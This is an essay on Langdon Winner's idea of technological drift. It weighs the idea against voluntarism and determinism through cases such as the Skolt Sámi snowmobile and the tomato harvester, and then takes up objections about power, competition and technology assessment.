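# Langdon Winner's idea of technological drift and its use in writing about AI

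## Whether societies choose their technologies: the question behind Winner's book

Technological drift is technical change that moves in many directions toward uncertain results, with little guidance from anyone. Langdon Winner (1977) offered the phrase in *Autonomous Technology* as a better label than "determinism" for how modern societies change. Winner is an American political theorist who earned all his degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, including a doctorate in 1973. He traces the book to a speech on the steps of a building there in December 1964, when a protester told the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. Writers on artificial intelligence who cite him today mostly cite his other ideas.

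The book studies a recurring idea, that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. Winner calls this idea "autonomous technology", using "technology" broadly to include organizations and ways of working as well as devices. Among the respected thinkers he cites, the physicist Werner Heisenberg compared the spread of technical civilization to a biological process beyond anyone's control. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist on whom Winner draws most, held that "technique", the whole body of rational methods in every field, obeys its own laws. Winner grants that all this sounds bizarre, and he asks which experiences lead sensible people to believe it. He gives no general answer about whether he believes it himself, because he finds some versions of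 the idea much more substantial than others.

### Two simple answers

Voluntarism is the view that people choose their technologies and so choose what follows from them. Winner presents the case for it fairly. Modernization is always the work of modernizers, such as James Watt with his steam engine or Alfred Sloan at General Motors, who had their own ideas and interests. Governments decide which industries to subsidize and which to restrain. Some have refused modern technology outright, as China did for a time in the nineteenth century.

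Winner complains that scholars who say societies choose their technologies rarely stick to that view. Clark Kerr, an economist who was president of the University of California when Winner was a student, called industrialization irreversible and expected it to sweep away nearly all earlier forms of society by the middle of the twenty-first century. If people really choose their technologies, it is hard to see how Kerr could know in advance that almost all of them would choose the same ones. The usual reply is that people choose freely within limits that the larger process sets. Winner thinks it is odd to call people free if they can only choose the next step in technical expansion. Critics of technology have a similar problem. Ellul describes an unstoppable process, but then tells his American readers that it will run as he describes only if people fail to assert themselves.

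Technological determinism is the opposite view, that technology is the main cause of social change and leaves people little choice about it. In its strong form, Winner says, it rests on two hypotheses. One is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of social life. The other is that changes in technology are the single most important source of change in society. Few thinkers have openly defended both. The anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and the lower layers shaping the higher ones.

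Winner thinks two standard objections have force. The first is about method. Climate, religion, markets, population and political structure also change societies, and no one has a way to show that technology matters more than they do. Technology is also partly a product of society. Japanese tools, for example, reflect Japanese traditions and differ from Italian tools that do the same job. The second objection, which voluntarists make, is that a new device gives people an option but doesn't force them to take it.

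Winner does not accept that these objections settle the matter. Railroads, electric power, mass communications and Taylorism (the minute planning of factory work by managers) plainly shaped how people live. He adds that, in an everyday sense, technology is meant to determine things, since a machine that did not produce a definite result would be useless. Social change does have many causes, but that does not explain how much of this shaping anyone decided on.

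### What Winner keeps from Marx

Winner goes to Karl Marx for a weaker claim that survives the objections. Marx distinguished the forces of production (tools, machines, energy sources and the labor that goes with them) from the relations of production (how people organize themselves to do the work, along with property and class). He argued that changes in the forces bring about changes in the relations. His best-known illustration pairs the hand mill with the feudal lord and the steam mill with the industrial capitalist.

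Winner rejects much of this. He says Marxism has failed notoriously as a science that predicts history, but some of Marx's observations do not depend on that science. One is that people do not choose their productive forces, because they inherit the accumulated results of earlier generations' discoveries and work. Winner concedes that "determinism" is perhaps too strong a word here. No law of history forbids a generation from reviewing its inheritance and deciding what to keep, so it could in principle do this, but in practice it does not occur to anyone to do so.

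The inheritance also shapes what people want. People have always needed to move about, but in a society built around cars and airlines, that need becomes a need for cars and airlines. Soap became a necessity only after industry could make it in quantity. Voluntarists usually treat wants as the fixed starting point for choices. If technology has already altered those wants, then people getting what they wanted is weaker evidence that they were in charge.

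Marx also wrote that the division of labor in early manufacturing found its best form through experience, "behind the backs" of the people involved. Winner reads him as doubting that people often get the chance to choose freely, not as denying that they can. People adjust to a new machine, others adjust to their adjustments, and over decades these partial adaptations add up to results that no one chose or controlled.

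Winner's example is the supertanker. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipowner, did decide to build a fleet of them, and the ships' designers decided how the hulls would be built and how the crews would work. If a badly built tanker breaks up on the shoals and oil covers the beaches, a consistent voluntarist would have to say that "we" chose the ship's design, the form of Onassis's company, the political conditions under which tankers sail, and the wreck. Winner replies that "we do not remember having been consulted."

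The voluntarist claim that society chose the oil spill would ordinarily mean that someone considered the spill, or at least the risk of it, as one option among others and took it. Onassis chose ships, motorists bought fuel at a certain price, and governments wrote shipping rules or let old ones stand. These were real decisions, but none of them was about the oil on the beach. A voluntarist could still say that a society which burns oil has accepted the risk of spills, but most of its members were born into the arrangement, and if going along with it counts as choosing, almost everything does. The shipowner may still have been negligent, and Winner himself says that part of the truth is that a few people make choices which bind the many. His claim is about the part of the outcome that those people's choices don't explain.

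### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

Winner's fullest case is the arrival of the snowmobile among the Skolt Sámi (Skolt Lapps in the older literature) of Sevettijärvi, in the far north of Finland. It is much smaller than the oil trade, so one observer could follow most of it. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto began living there in 1958, some years before the first snowmobile arrived, and returned repeatedly over the following decade. Rogers (1983) includes many of Pelto's figures in his account of the case in *Diffusion of Innovations*.

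The Skolts lived by herding half-tame reindeer. They ate the meat, made clothes and shoes from the hides, traveled by reindeer sled, and sold surplus meat to buy flour, sugar and tea. Families owned herds of about equal size, and a child received a reindeer for a first tooth and another on a name day. In late 1961 a Canadian snowmobile, the Ski-Doo, went on show in the regional capital, Rovaniemi. A schoolteacher bought it for fishing trips and found it useful for hauling wood. In the winter of 1962–63 Sevettijärvi had two machines for herding. Three more came the next season, then five, eight and sixteen, and by 1971 nearly all of the 72 households owned at least one.

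The herders had good reasons to adopt snowmobiles. A shopping trip to Norway and back took three days by sled and five hours by snowmobile. *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes how snowmobiles changed herding in neighboring Utsjoki, where Finnish herders first used them. Before, men stayed in the backlands with their animals for several weeks at a time and could manage one or two main roundups a season. In 1968–69, herders used about forty snowmobiles to bring in 5,110 reindeer over six main roundups, and the drivers went home at night while gathering a herd.

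Those weeks in the backlands had also kept the reindeer used to people. Once the herders stopped spending them there, the animals went nearly wild, and herders needed a group of machines to round them up. The number of calves fell too. Rogers attributes this to the herds running in fright, while Winner says only that the strain on pregnant females may have been the cause. A new machine also cost about $1,000, plus roughly $425 a year for fuel and repairs, in a community that had lived close to subsistence. Herders slaughtered more animals to pay the bills, which shrank the herds further.

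Before the snowmobile, the average household had 52 reindeer. In 1971 it had 12, and about two-thirds of households had given up herding, most of them without finding other work. One family, which had bought a snowmobile fairly early, owned a third of all the reindeer in the community. If the figure of 12 is an average over all 72 households, the third who were still herding had an average of about 36 animals each, or closer to 25 without the largest owner. So most of the households that kept herding also had smaller herds than before.

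The social order changed along with the herds. In *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, Helander-Renvall highlights two of Pelto's terms. "De-localisation" is growing dependence on things from outside, such as commercially sold fuel. "Techno-economic differentiation" is the split between households that could afford to keep up with the machinery and those that could not. Skolts who had known only herding worked for others for wages or became unemployed, a condition new to their culture. Families came to need washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and whether a family could buy them depended largely on how well it had managed with the snowmobile. Winner sees these changes as a small-scale version of the whole industrial revolution.

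The before-and-after figures alone can't show how much of this decline the snowmobile caused. Hard winters also killed reindeer in the region in those years. Müller-Wille and Pelto mention in a note that several hundred starved in the neighbouring Utsjoki district in the spring of 1968 after a very hard winter. The longer decline has other causes as well. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, found that every Skolt in Sevettijärvi made a living from reindeer in 1951 and only a quarter did in 2002. Itkonen agrees that the cost of machines drove many herders out in the 1960s, but also blames later state policy, which subsidised only owners of 80 or more reindeer.

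Evidence from elsewhere counts more heavily against strict determinism. Nakada (2021), who surveyed four cases among forest herders in the Russian republic of Sakha, points out that changes like those in Sevettijärvi did not happen everywhere people adopted the snowmobile. Itkonen notes that herding on Russia's Kola Peninsula mechanized while state organizations owned most of the animals. Private herds, cash costs and the lack of any common rule about machines probably caused much of the change in Finland. Helander-Renvall reports that snowmobiles also had good effects, giving herders more time with their families and young men in particular a way to succeed.

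The case also counts against voluntarism, because the choice changed as the machines spread. The first buyers in the region were mostly wealthy, influential herders who could afford an experiment. Their advantage then forced the others either to buy a machine, at great expense, or to leave herding, as Müller-Wille and Pelto describe. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sled was seventy years old, and he eventually bought a snowmobile too. He chose to buy it, but by then he could no longer choose to go on living in a community that herded with sleds.

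Pelto asked much the same question when he considered why the Skolts, who were so attached to their reindeer, did not resist. According to Rogers, he answered that the Skolts never had a point at which they could have discussed the likely results and decided whether to go ahead. They could not have foreseen most of the results. And because Skolt society was individualistic and the first adopters gained, nobody could have stopped the rest from following.

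Pelto concluded that neither "techno-economic determinism" nor "cultural causation" could explain what he had seen. Winner takes from the study a distinction between real choices and adaptive responses to conditions that a new order has already brought. In 1962 a few herders chose a faster way of doing their work, and they knew what they were buying. But no one in Sevettijärvi ever chose its effects, which would have meant weighing wild reindeer, yearly fuel bills and one family owning a third of the herd against the hours saved.

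## Technological drift: the definition and the argument

After the snowmobile case, Winner finds "determinism" a poor name for results that nobody chose, because it suggests a process that follows laws to a fixed end, and he sees no such end. He thinks the American economist Heilbroner came closer to the problem. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) concluded that technological determinism belongs to one historical period, in which technical change has broken loose but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary." Winner replies that perhaps the right label for this condition is "not determinism at all but, instead, technological drift."

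Heilbroner described the period as the time of "high capitalism and low socialism", a phrase missing from Winner's quotation, which comes from a 1970 collection of Heilbroner's essays. The phrase matters because Heilbroner's explanation is economic. Once markets decided which inventions spread, technical change came to feel like an impersonal force, and belief in laissez-faire kept governments from softening the disruption. On this account, the problem lasts until the public gains far more control over technology than it has ever had. Winner says little about markets at this point and looks for the cause in what people expect technology to do for them.

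Heilbroner also believed that the technology of production advances along a single path. The steam mill had to come after the hand mill, because it required a knowledge of steam and the skill to cast large iron cylinders accurately. A single path is still compatible with drift, because the order in which machines become possible does not determine what a society will do with them. Heilbroner himself could not say whether computers would bring a new kind of capitalist or a commissar.

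Winner describes societies "going adrift in a vast sea of 'unintended consequences.'" The phrase sums up an account he finds in many writers of his time. In this account, people develop technologies with only a few narrow considerations in mind, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Except in cases of extreme danger or disaster, almost no means exist to control the results. People still control each tool they use, but this helps little when the trouble comes from all the tools together. Winner accepts much of this account, though he calls it a "litany" and argues that the consequences are less unintended than it suggests.

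### Interest groups that form too late

Winner first uses the story to criticize American pluralism, a theory of democracy that he traces from James Madison to the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl. According to the theory, people see their own interests, organize around them and compete with other organized groups for scarce resources. This process protects people only if they realize in time that they have interests to defend.

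People often don't know how a new technology will affect them. No group can form around an effect nobody has foreseen, and some effects arrive quickly or are irreversible. By the time the people harmed find one another, they can ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits, but it is too late to ask whether the thing should happen at all. Winner suggests that "barndoor closure", or acting only after the harm is done, may join the pork barrel as a standard practice of democratic politics. His examples are pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology.

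He adds in a note that the winners have no such difficulty, since everyone assumes their success from the start. This gives them an early advantage, even if no one planned it. A manufacturer knows what it hopes to gain from a machine and can lobby for it before the first sale, when the people who will lose by it may not yet know who they are.

Law and policy can lengthen the delay. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts mostly react to obvious wrongs, and that legislators and administrators often want evidence of harm before they act. So even if a group forms early, people may not listen to it until the damage has occurred.

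But there are exceptions. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, described one to Koch in *Responsible Innovation in a Messy World*. Britain, where the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born, treated the technique as a subject for ethical debate as well as a clinical procedure, and regulated it accordingly. People could see what was at stake as soon as the technique worked. Some effects are also easier to undo than Winner's account allows. A city can become quieter once enough residents complain, though people who lose their privacy may never get it back. Winner's argument works best for effects that build up slowly and are hard to reverse.

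The usual remedy in Winner's day was to study the effects of new technologies in advance and alert the people who stood to lose. Winner doubts that more data will be enough. He observes that writers on the subject alternate between describing technology as a cause with measurable impacts and insisting that people are free to choose. He thinks this shows they are confused about choice and control, and he asks what kind of thing an unintended consequence is.

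### Which effects count as drift

Some unintended consequences occur in purely physical systems. The simple ones are easy to trace, as when someone dumps mercury into a brook and it harms wildlife downstream. Others come from many small causes that accumulate, and these consequences are much harder for researchers to trace.

Winner thinks the language of cause and effect is not enough to describe how technology affects people and societies, even where it seems to fit, as when automation puts people out of work. His reason is that many of these effects come about through people's own desires and choices. A new device opens up possibilities, and its inventor often cannot tell which of them others will take up. Philo Farnsworth, who developed an early television tube, had very little sense of what it would mean for society.

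Winner points to a long tradition of thinkers who held that any action, whether or not it involves machines, has consequences that the person who takes it cannot foresee or control. The Athenian poet and lawgiver Solon warned that no one can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Hannah Arendt, the twentieth-century political philosopher, wrote that each act sets off a chain reaction among other people, so that its meaning becomes clear only when the chain is complete. If this tradition is right, some consequences of any innovation will always be impossible to foresee. But if drift consisted only of these consequences, it would be an unavoidable part of all human action, and there would be little reason to complain of it.

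The most important distinction in Winner's argument is between effects that no one could have foreseen and effects that people could have foreseen and limited but did not. He puts pollution, unemployment and crowded cities largely in the second group, saying they "could very well have been foreseen and avoided." His plainest example is noise. Anyone could have predicted that cities would grow louder, and could have set limits before the noise became a danger to health. Yet people found themselves "both surprised and impotent—victims of technological drift."

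Some effects on Winner's list are much easier to foresee than others. People can easily predict that more engines will make more noise, but the generation gap, which is also on his list, is much harder to predict because it requires seeing that a machine will alter relations between parents and children. Winner does not say how to tell in advance which effects people could have foreseen, and once something has happened, it is easy to believe that someone should have seen it coming.

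### The unintention in every plan

To explain why people do nothing about foreseeable harms, Winner looks at how they talk about unintended consequences. People almost always use the phrase for something bad, because pleasant surprises need no special attention. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, finds the same imbalance in medicine, where harmful side effects of drugs get far more public attention than unexpected benefits. Yet such benefits are common. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart and circulatory conditions and later found uses for them in more than twenty.

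Winner also says that unintended consequences are "not not intended". By this he means that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. His argument from there has five steps:

1. Technologies always do more than their makers planned.
2. People in industrial societies know this, and when they support an innovation they are partly hoping for benefits that no one has planned.
3. They put up with the unplanned harms as necessary evils and do little to prevent them.
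4. Every plan to innovate therefore contains an unstated expectation of results outside the plan, which Winner calls an "unintention".
5. A society that goes on innovating in this way has committed itself to a drift, and it calls this drift progress.

He supports this by imagining a world in which every technology did exactly what its makers had in mind and nothing else. It would be far more constricted than the present world, and few people would want to live in it. Technology, Winner writes, "is most productive when its ultimate range of results is neither foreseen nor controlled." He thinks Western societies have acted on this belief for two hundred years without often stating it. It also explains why people regard utopians as fools for wanting to know how things would turn out before they began.

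Winner calls the resulting pattern "voluntary determinism". It is deterministic because effects accumulate and people adapt to them, much as a strict determinist would expect. It is voluntary because the society keeps going on these terms and prefers not to ask where it is heading. Winner says the arrangement serves people as long as they do not demand to know the outcomes too early.

The computer is one of Winner's examples. Asking beforehand what it would mean for civilized life, and then planning the changes, would have gone entirely against how such work normally proceeds. The people who increase a machine's computing power seldom take an interest in all its possible uses, and those who manage a particular use know very little about its social effects. Even if each group does its job well, no one is responsible for asking what the computer will mean for civilized life.

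Winner's other example is television. He writes that children had been watching it for almost thirty years when social scientists suddenly began to study how it affected them. He exaggerates the delay, since the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues published a large study of television and children in Britain in 1958. But even that early study came after millions of households already had a set.

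### How well the argument holds

Many successful technologies have developed in ways their makers did not plan, and Rosenberg collects many cases. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points, such as a ship and the shore, and did not think of broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to the telephone business. Lasers and optical fiber later transformed that business. But Rosenberg chose these cases for their economic importance, and he says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. Winner's "always" is too strong for technologies in general, but it fits those that spread widely, which are the ones his argument depends on.

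The same cases cast doubt on the claim that people count on unplanned benefits. Marconi had a specific market in mind. Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000, which is hard to understand if its managers expected inventions to do more than anyone had planned. Rosenberg reports that firms spend around 80 percent of their research and development money on improving existing products, and such work usually has a fairly specific aim. So if an "unintention" is something in the planner's mind, it is doubtful that every plan for innovation contains one.

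The claim is more believable as a description of a whole culture. Winner's evidence is how people react when anyone proposes limits. In 1969 a National Academy of Sciences panel on the assessment of technology repeatedly assured its readers that it did not want to restrain technology, which Winner compares to a ritual oath. The novelist Ayn Rand declared that "a restricted technology is a contradiction in terms." These remarks show that some influential people thought open-ended innovation was good in itself, but they are thin evidence for a claim about two centuries of Western history.

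The argument also has a logical gap, because doing nothing to prevent a result is not the same as intending it. Someone who buys a car without thinking about noise has no intention concerning noise. Winner moves from the absence of precautions to an unintention that is "just as much a part of our calculations" as the stated goal, and the double negative makes this step look smaller than it is. A weaker version of the argument holds. People who welcome unknown benefits, knowing that unknown harms usually come with them, have accepted a risk. They are responsible for taking it, and for declining to assess it when they could have, but they did not necessarily intend each harm.

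Winner's use of "we" in this part of the book is also a problem. He rejects the voluntarist claim that "we" chose the supertanker wreck, yet here he writes that unplanned results are part of "our" intentions and that "we" are committed to the drift. If most people never had a say, it is hard to see how they can be committed to it. The argument is more consistent if the unintention belongs mainly to those who plan, fund and promote new technologies, and everyone else's commitment is little more than going along.

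The computer is a weaker example than noise. Someone who asked in 1949 what it would mean for civilized life would probably have found little to worry about. According to Rosenberg, the prevailing view was that a few machines could probably satisfy the whole world's demand. This was understandable at the time, because the first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long, and was bound to be unreliable. People failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more dependable computers would become. Winner is right that almost nobody was supposed to ask, but in this case asking early would not have helped much, though continuing to ask as the machines improved might have.

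### Effects and requirements

Drift concerns the effects of a technology. Winner treats a technology's requirements separately, under the name "technological imperative". He argues that a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. A car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and highways before it can be an ordinary part of life. Some requirements are instrumental, meaning that the device will not function without other equipment and organizations. Others are economic, and concern the supply of resources such as energy, materials and labor. A technology can even create a shortage. Winner's example is human hearts, which were not in short supply until surgeons could transplant them.

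An imperative rests on practical reasoning. If people want a result and have chosen a means to it, they must also supply everything the means needs. Winner takes his main illustration from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery in the industrial revolution increased the demand for coal and steam engines, and the engines needed iron, which took still more coal to make. The need to move all these goods created an opening for railroads and steamships, which used more iron and fuel.

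In time, a technology's requirements acquire moral force. Once people depend on electricity for basic activities, building enough power plants seems like good sense, and anyone who objects looks foolish or malicious.

An imperative therefore differs from drift in how much people know and intend. Engineers who lay a railroad do so deliberately and know what it is for. People can even meet a technology's requirements before it arrives, as when governments of poorer countries reorganize schools, work and family life to industrialize. Nobody can prepare this way for an unforeseen effect. In Sevettijärvi, the snowmobile required yearly spending on fuel and repairs, and one of its effects was that the reindeer returned to the wild.

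Choice and drift are not always easy to tell apart. Winner says that people often do not know in advance what a new technology will require, and he compares this to having a child. Someone may choose deliberately and still discover years later what the choice demands, and meeting those demands then becomes part of the drift. The people who bought the first cars, for example, did not choose a national highway system, but each new driver made one harder to refuse.

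An imperative also holds only as long as people want the result and stay with the chosen means. Heilbroner argues that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce, as the steam mill required people who could keep to a strict factory schedule. But he also cites S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote on the history of invention and warned against the common belief that the typewriter brought women into offices. Japan also had women office workers, with practically no help from typewriters. An apparent requirement of a machine may be only one of several ways to get the work done.

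### Whether drift is a kind of determinism

Some readers classify drift under technological determinism, the label Winner wanted it to replace. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, explains his "technological drift" as a buildup of unintended and unanticipated consequences that people adapt to instead of trying to control. This explanation is fair, but classifying drift as determinism is misleading, because Winner does not think that technology has a fixed destination and says that many of its effects were avoidable.

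The political scientist Bruce Bimber has offered a stricter test of technological determinism. According to a review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, Bimber separates three ideas that go by that name. One concerns norms, one concerns unintended consequences, and one, which he calls "nomological", holds that technology produces social effects according to laws. Bimber argues that only the nomological kind should be called determinism. By this standard drift is not determinism, because it concerns unintended consequences and follows no law. The reviewer gives Heilbroner's essay as an example of the nomological kind, so Winner drew his alternative to determinism partly from a writer whom others count as a determinist.

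Stilgoe also rejects the determinist reading. In the interview with Koch, he contrasts Winner with Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, who thanks Winner in the acknowledgements of *What Technology Wants*. As Stilgoe describes it, Kelly's book treats technology as a living system with its own desires, to which people can only adapt. Stilgoe says Winner instead asked how technology comes to seem out of control and what this means for attempts to control it.

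He is right about Winner, but he goes further in the other direction himself, saying that technologies are out of control "only if we choose them to be out ..." Winner's argument about drift gives a reason to doubt this. A society can let its technologies get out of control without deciding to, because the people who might object often don't learn what is at stake until they are living with the results.

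## Three objections: power, competition and foresight

Drift is a convenient diagnosis for anyone who profited from a technology, because if nobody steered it toward its results, nobody has to answer for them. The people who profited may have planned those results, or at least bet on them, even if they look like an accident to the people harmed.

### Who gains

Winner himself provides some of the best evidence for this objection. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he argues that the design of a machine or structure can give some people power over others before anyone puts it to its official use (Winner, 1986). The essay, first published in 1980, three years after the book, describes two ways in which technologies can be political. A particular design can settle a dispute within a community, and some technologies seem to require, or at least to suit, a particular kind of political order. As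 an example of the second, Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state.

People sometimes adopt a technology for its political effects. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new molding machines in his Chicago reaper factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. But McCormick was fighting the skilled molders' union, and he bought the machines so that he could replace its members with unskilled workers. The union was gone by the time he gave the machines up, which was the intended result of the purchase rather than a side effect of modernization.

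Winner's best-known example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, he says Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Historians have since disputed this, partly because the parkways' rules already excluded buses.

The mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case, because it involved no such plan. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s on. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and does in one pass what crews of pickers did in three or four. Breeders produced a tougher, less tasty tomato to survive the handling. The machine saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s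 to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. (The machine had some help. In 1964 the US government ended the program that brought Mexican laborers to American farms, which gave growers another reason to mechanize.)

Lawyers for farm workers and others sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their argument would end all research with any practical use. As far as Winner knows, nobody alleged a plot, and two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. He concludes that neither "intended" nor "unintended" describes what happened, because research at public agricultural colleges had favored large farm businesses for decades before anyone designed this machine.

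The harvester only partly fits the idea of drift. Nobody decided that 85 percent of the growers should be forced out. But Winner had defined drift as movement toward highly uncertain destinations, and this one was not very uncertain. Anyone who knew the price of the machine and the size of an ordinary farm could have guessed who would gain. One such result might be bad luck. But if the same groups gain from one innovation after another, technical change has a direction even though nobody planned it, and "drift" is the wrong word for it. Distinguishing bad luck from a consistent direction requires looking at who gains across many innovations, which Winner did not do in the 1977 passage.

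Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object to the phrase "unintended consequences". They describe a composite of several conversations they have had about a "smart city" system that would manage traffic centrally and clear the way for ambulances. A scholar points out that the system would make mass surveillance possible, that one successful attack could spread across a whole city, and that patients would still have to wait at the hospital. The system's admirer is not surprised by any of this. He agrees that "there are always unintended consequences", considers the matter closed, and thinks the problems are someone else's job.

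The phrase can do this, they argue, because its meaning has shifted. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, and later writers substituted "unintended", which means something different. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness, but expects it and tells the patient not to drive. When people treat the two words as synonyms, they overlook effects that are expected but not intended, and those who expected a harm can talk as though they had not. Parvin and Pollock add that when an unplanned result turns out well, people readily claim it as their own.

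Winner partly anticipated this objection. He counts foreseeable effects that nobody limits as unintended, but he doesn't accept a lack of intention as an excuse. Still, the victims of drift in his account are taken by surprise, unlike the admirer of smart cities. His idea therefore needs a qualification. If a manufacturer foresaw a harm, stood to gain and kept quiet, the result was not drift for the manufacturer, even if it was for everyone else. A single composite conversation can't show how often people use the phrase as an excuse, and Parvin and Pollock concede that nobody can know the designers' intentions. But it is often possible to find out what designers expected and what they did about it, and this is worth doing before calling a result drift.

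### Rivals who cannot stop alone

Competition can push people into adopting a technology that none of them wants. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this argument in 2015 and called it "military–economic adaptationism". A state or firm that adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed can defeat, outsell or outlast its rivals, so they copy it or lose ground. Eventually most of the survivors have the technology, whatever their people thought of it. Nobody has to intend this outcome, just as nobody has to intend the results of natural selection.

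China's early railways show how this works. In 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway, a short line near Shanghai, and tore it up. China began building railways in earnest after it lost a war in 1895 to Japan, which had industrialized quickly. Voluntarists can cite China's refusal of modern technology, but China could sustain that refusal only until a rival that had adopted the technology defeated it.

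Dafoe does not think this makes every detail of technology inevitable. He holds that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mostly on the scale they study. Someone studying one factory or town will find people arguing over designs and sometimes winning, but most of the resulting differences disappear when one compares many states over a century.

Competition is a better explanation than Winner's "unintention" of which technologies spread. The later snowmobile buyers in Sevettijärvi had little choice once their neighbors had snowmobiles, whether or not they hoped for unplanned benefits. Heavy competition also pushes technical change fairly predictably toward whatever helps a competitor win, which counts against Winner's picture of currents running in all directions.

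But rivalry selects only for what helps a competitor win. Snowmobiles spread because they were fast. Wild reindeer were a side effect of that speed and gave no competitor an advantage. City noise is also a side effect, and a firm that makes more of it loses almost nothing to its rivals. So competition explains why people find it hard to refuse a technology, but drift is still a fair description of the side effects, which build up as long as they are too slow or too widely spread to decide who wins.

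Winner's account allows for this, since he ends his chapter by saying that technical change gets out of control through a process in the world together with a disposition in people to let it continue. Dafoe describes a process of that kind, while unintention is a disposition. The difference matters most for remedies. If people let a technology run because they expect good surprises, changing their minds might be enough. But if their rivals are forcing them to continue, they cannot stop without some agreement among the rivals, even if they have entirely changed their minds.

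Appeals to competition can also be an excuse. Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable, and treats such beliefs as an obstacle to democratic control. Competition among tomato growers explains why those who could afford a harvester bought one, but not, by itself, why a public university spent decades developing it.

### Whether foresight can steer

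Technology assessment is the organized study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions before those effects take hold. Its defenders accept much of what Winner says about groups that form too late, but see this as a problem that institutions can fix. One report he discusses, by the physicist Harvey Brooks, the economist Herbert Simon and others, attributed the presumption that new technologies are harmless to the fact that no group or institution had the job of making the strongest possible case against them. It called for government agencies to spread a deeper understanding of technology and involve many more parts of society in assessing it.

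Winner mocks this as liberalism patching itself up with more studies, more funding and "an alarm clock under the pillow". In his last chapter, he argues more seriously that the technology these reformers want to legislate for is already a form of legislation, because it sets the conditions under which people live. Regulators work inside those conditions too, and they come to adjust their aims to the means available, which he calls "reverse adaptation". For example, regulators in a country that depends on cars may limit exhaust fumes strictly without ever considering whether the country should depend on cars. Winner thinks the decision to use a technology at all matters far more than any decision about how to use it.

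He overstates this, and his later essay gives the details more weight. There Winner says that some choices about technology are a plain yes or no, while others concern design and can be just as critical. Electronic sorters, added after the tomato harvester was in use, changed its effects on wealth and power in California farming. An assessment that came too late to stop the harvester could still have helped people make decisions about the sorters.

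The United States did try technology assessment. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, a prize lecture, Winner (2021) describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to advise it. With a small staff and a modest budget, the office sponsored hundreds of studies on subjects such as computing, energy and transportation. Winner attended a couple of its meetings, where experts sat around an inner rectangle of tables and observers, many of them from business, sat around the outside. At one meeting, the experts spent the day on the privacy of data held in government and corporate computers. As he remembers it, the general feeling among the observers was that assessment was fine so long as Congress did not interfere with companies' plans. Proposals to include ordinary citizens failed. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, the new Speaker of the House, Newt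 Gingrich, ended the office's funding.

Winner is not neutral about the office. According to *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (Bennett, 2021), he published an attack on the technology assessment movement in 1972, the year the office began, and has repeatedly mourned the office since it closed. He says it was "never especially consequential" but mattered for the kind of public involvement it suggested was possible. Because the office could only advise, its history is a poor test of whether foresight can steer technology, but it does show that an institution for foresight needs political protection. Winner notes that similar bodies survived in several European countries and guesses that stronger social democracy is the reason.

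In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge offered a more general reason for doubt, which he called the "dilemma of control". As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a new technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build their lives around it. Early on, nobody knows enough to regulate it well. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's point that by the time people discover the harm, the technology is often so much a part of economic and social life that controlling it is extremely difficult.

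The dilemma and drift overlap, but they are different claims. Collingridge explains why people who want to control a technology may fail. With city noise, people lacked the will to act, so better forecasts would do little to reduce it. They would help more with effects that people failed to foresee, if anyone can make such forecasts.

Andrews thinks people can do better than they do, and he uses the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals long used in refrigerators, to test both halves of the dilemma. General Motors' Frigidaire division had them by 1930, and they were an improvement because they were neither reactive nor flammable. By 1934 scientists had established that the ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation, but nobody connected CFCs with damage to that layer until 1974, when the chemicals were everywhere in the atmosphere. In 1975, observations going back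 to 1957 confirmed the link. In 1987 a global treaty phased out the most damaging types, though a somewhat smaller ozone hole persists.

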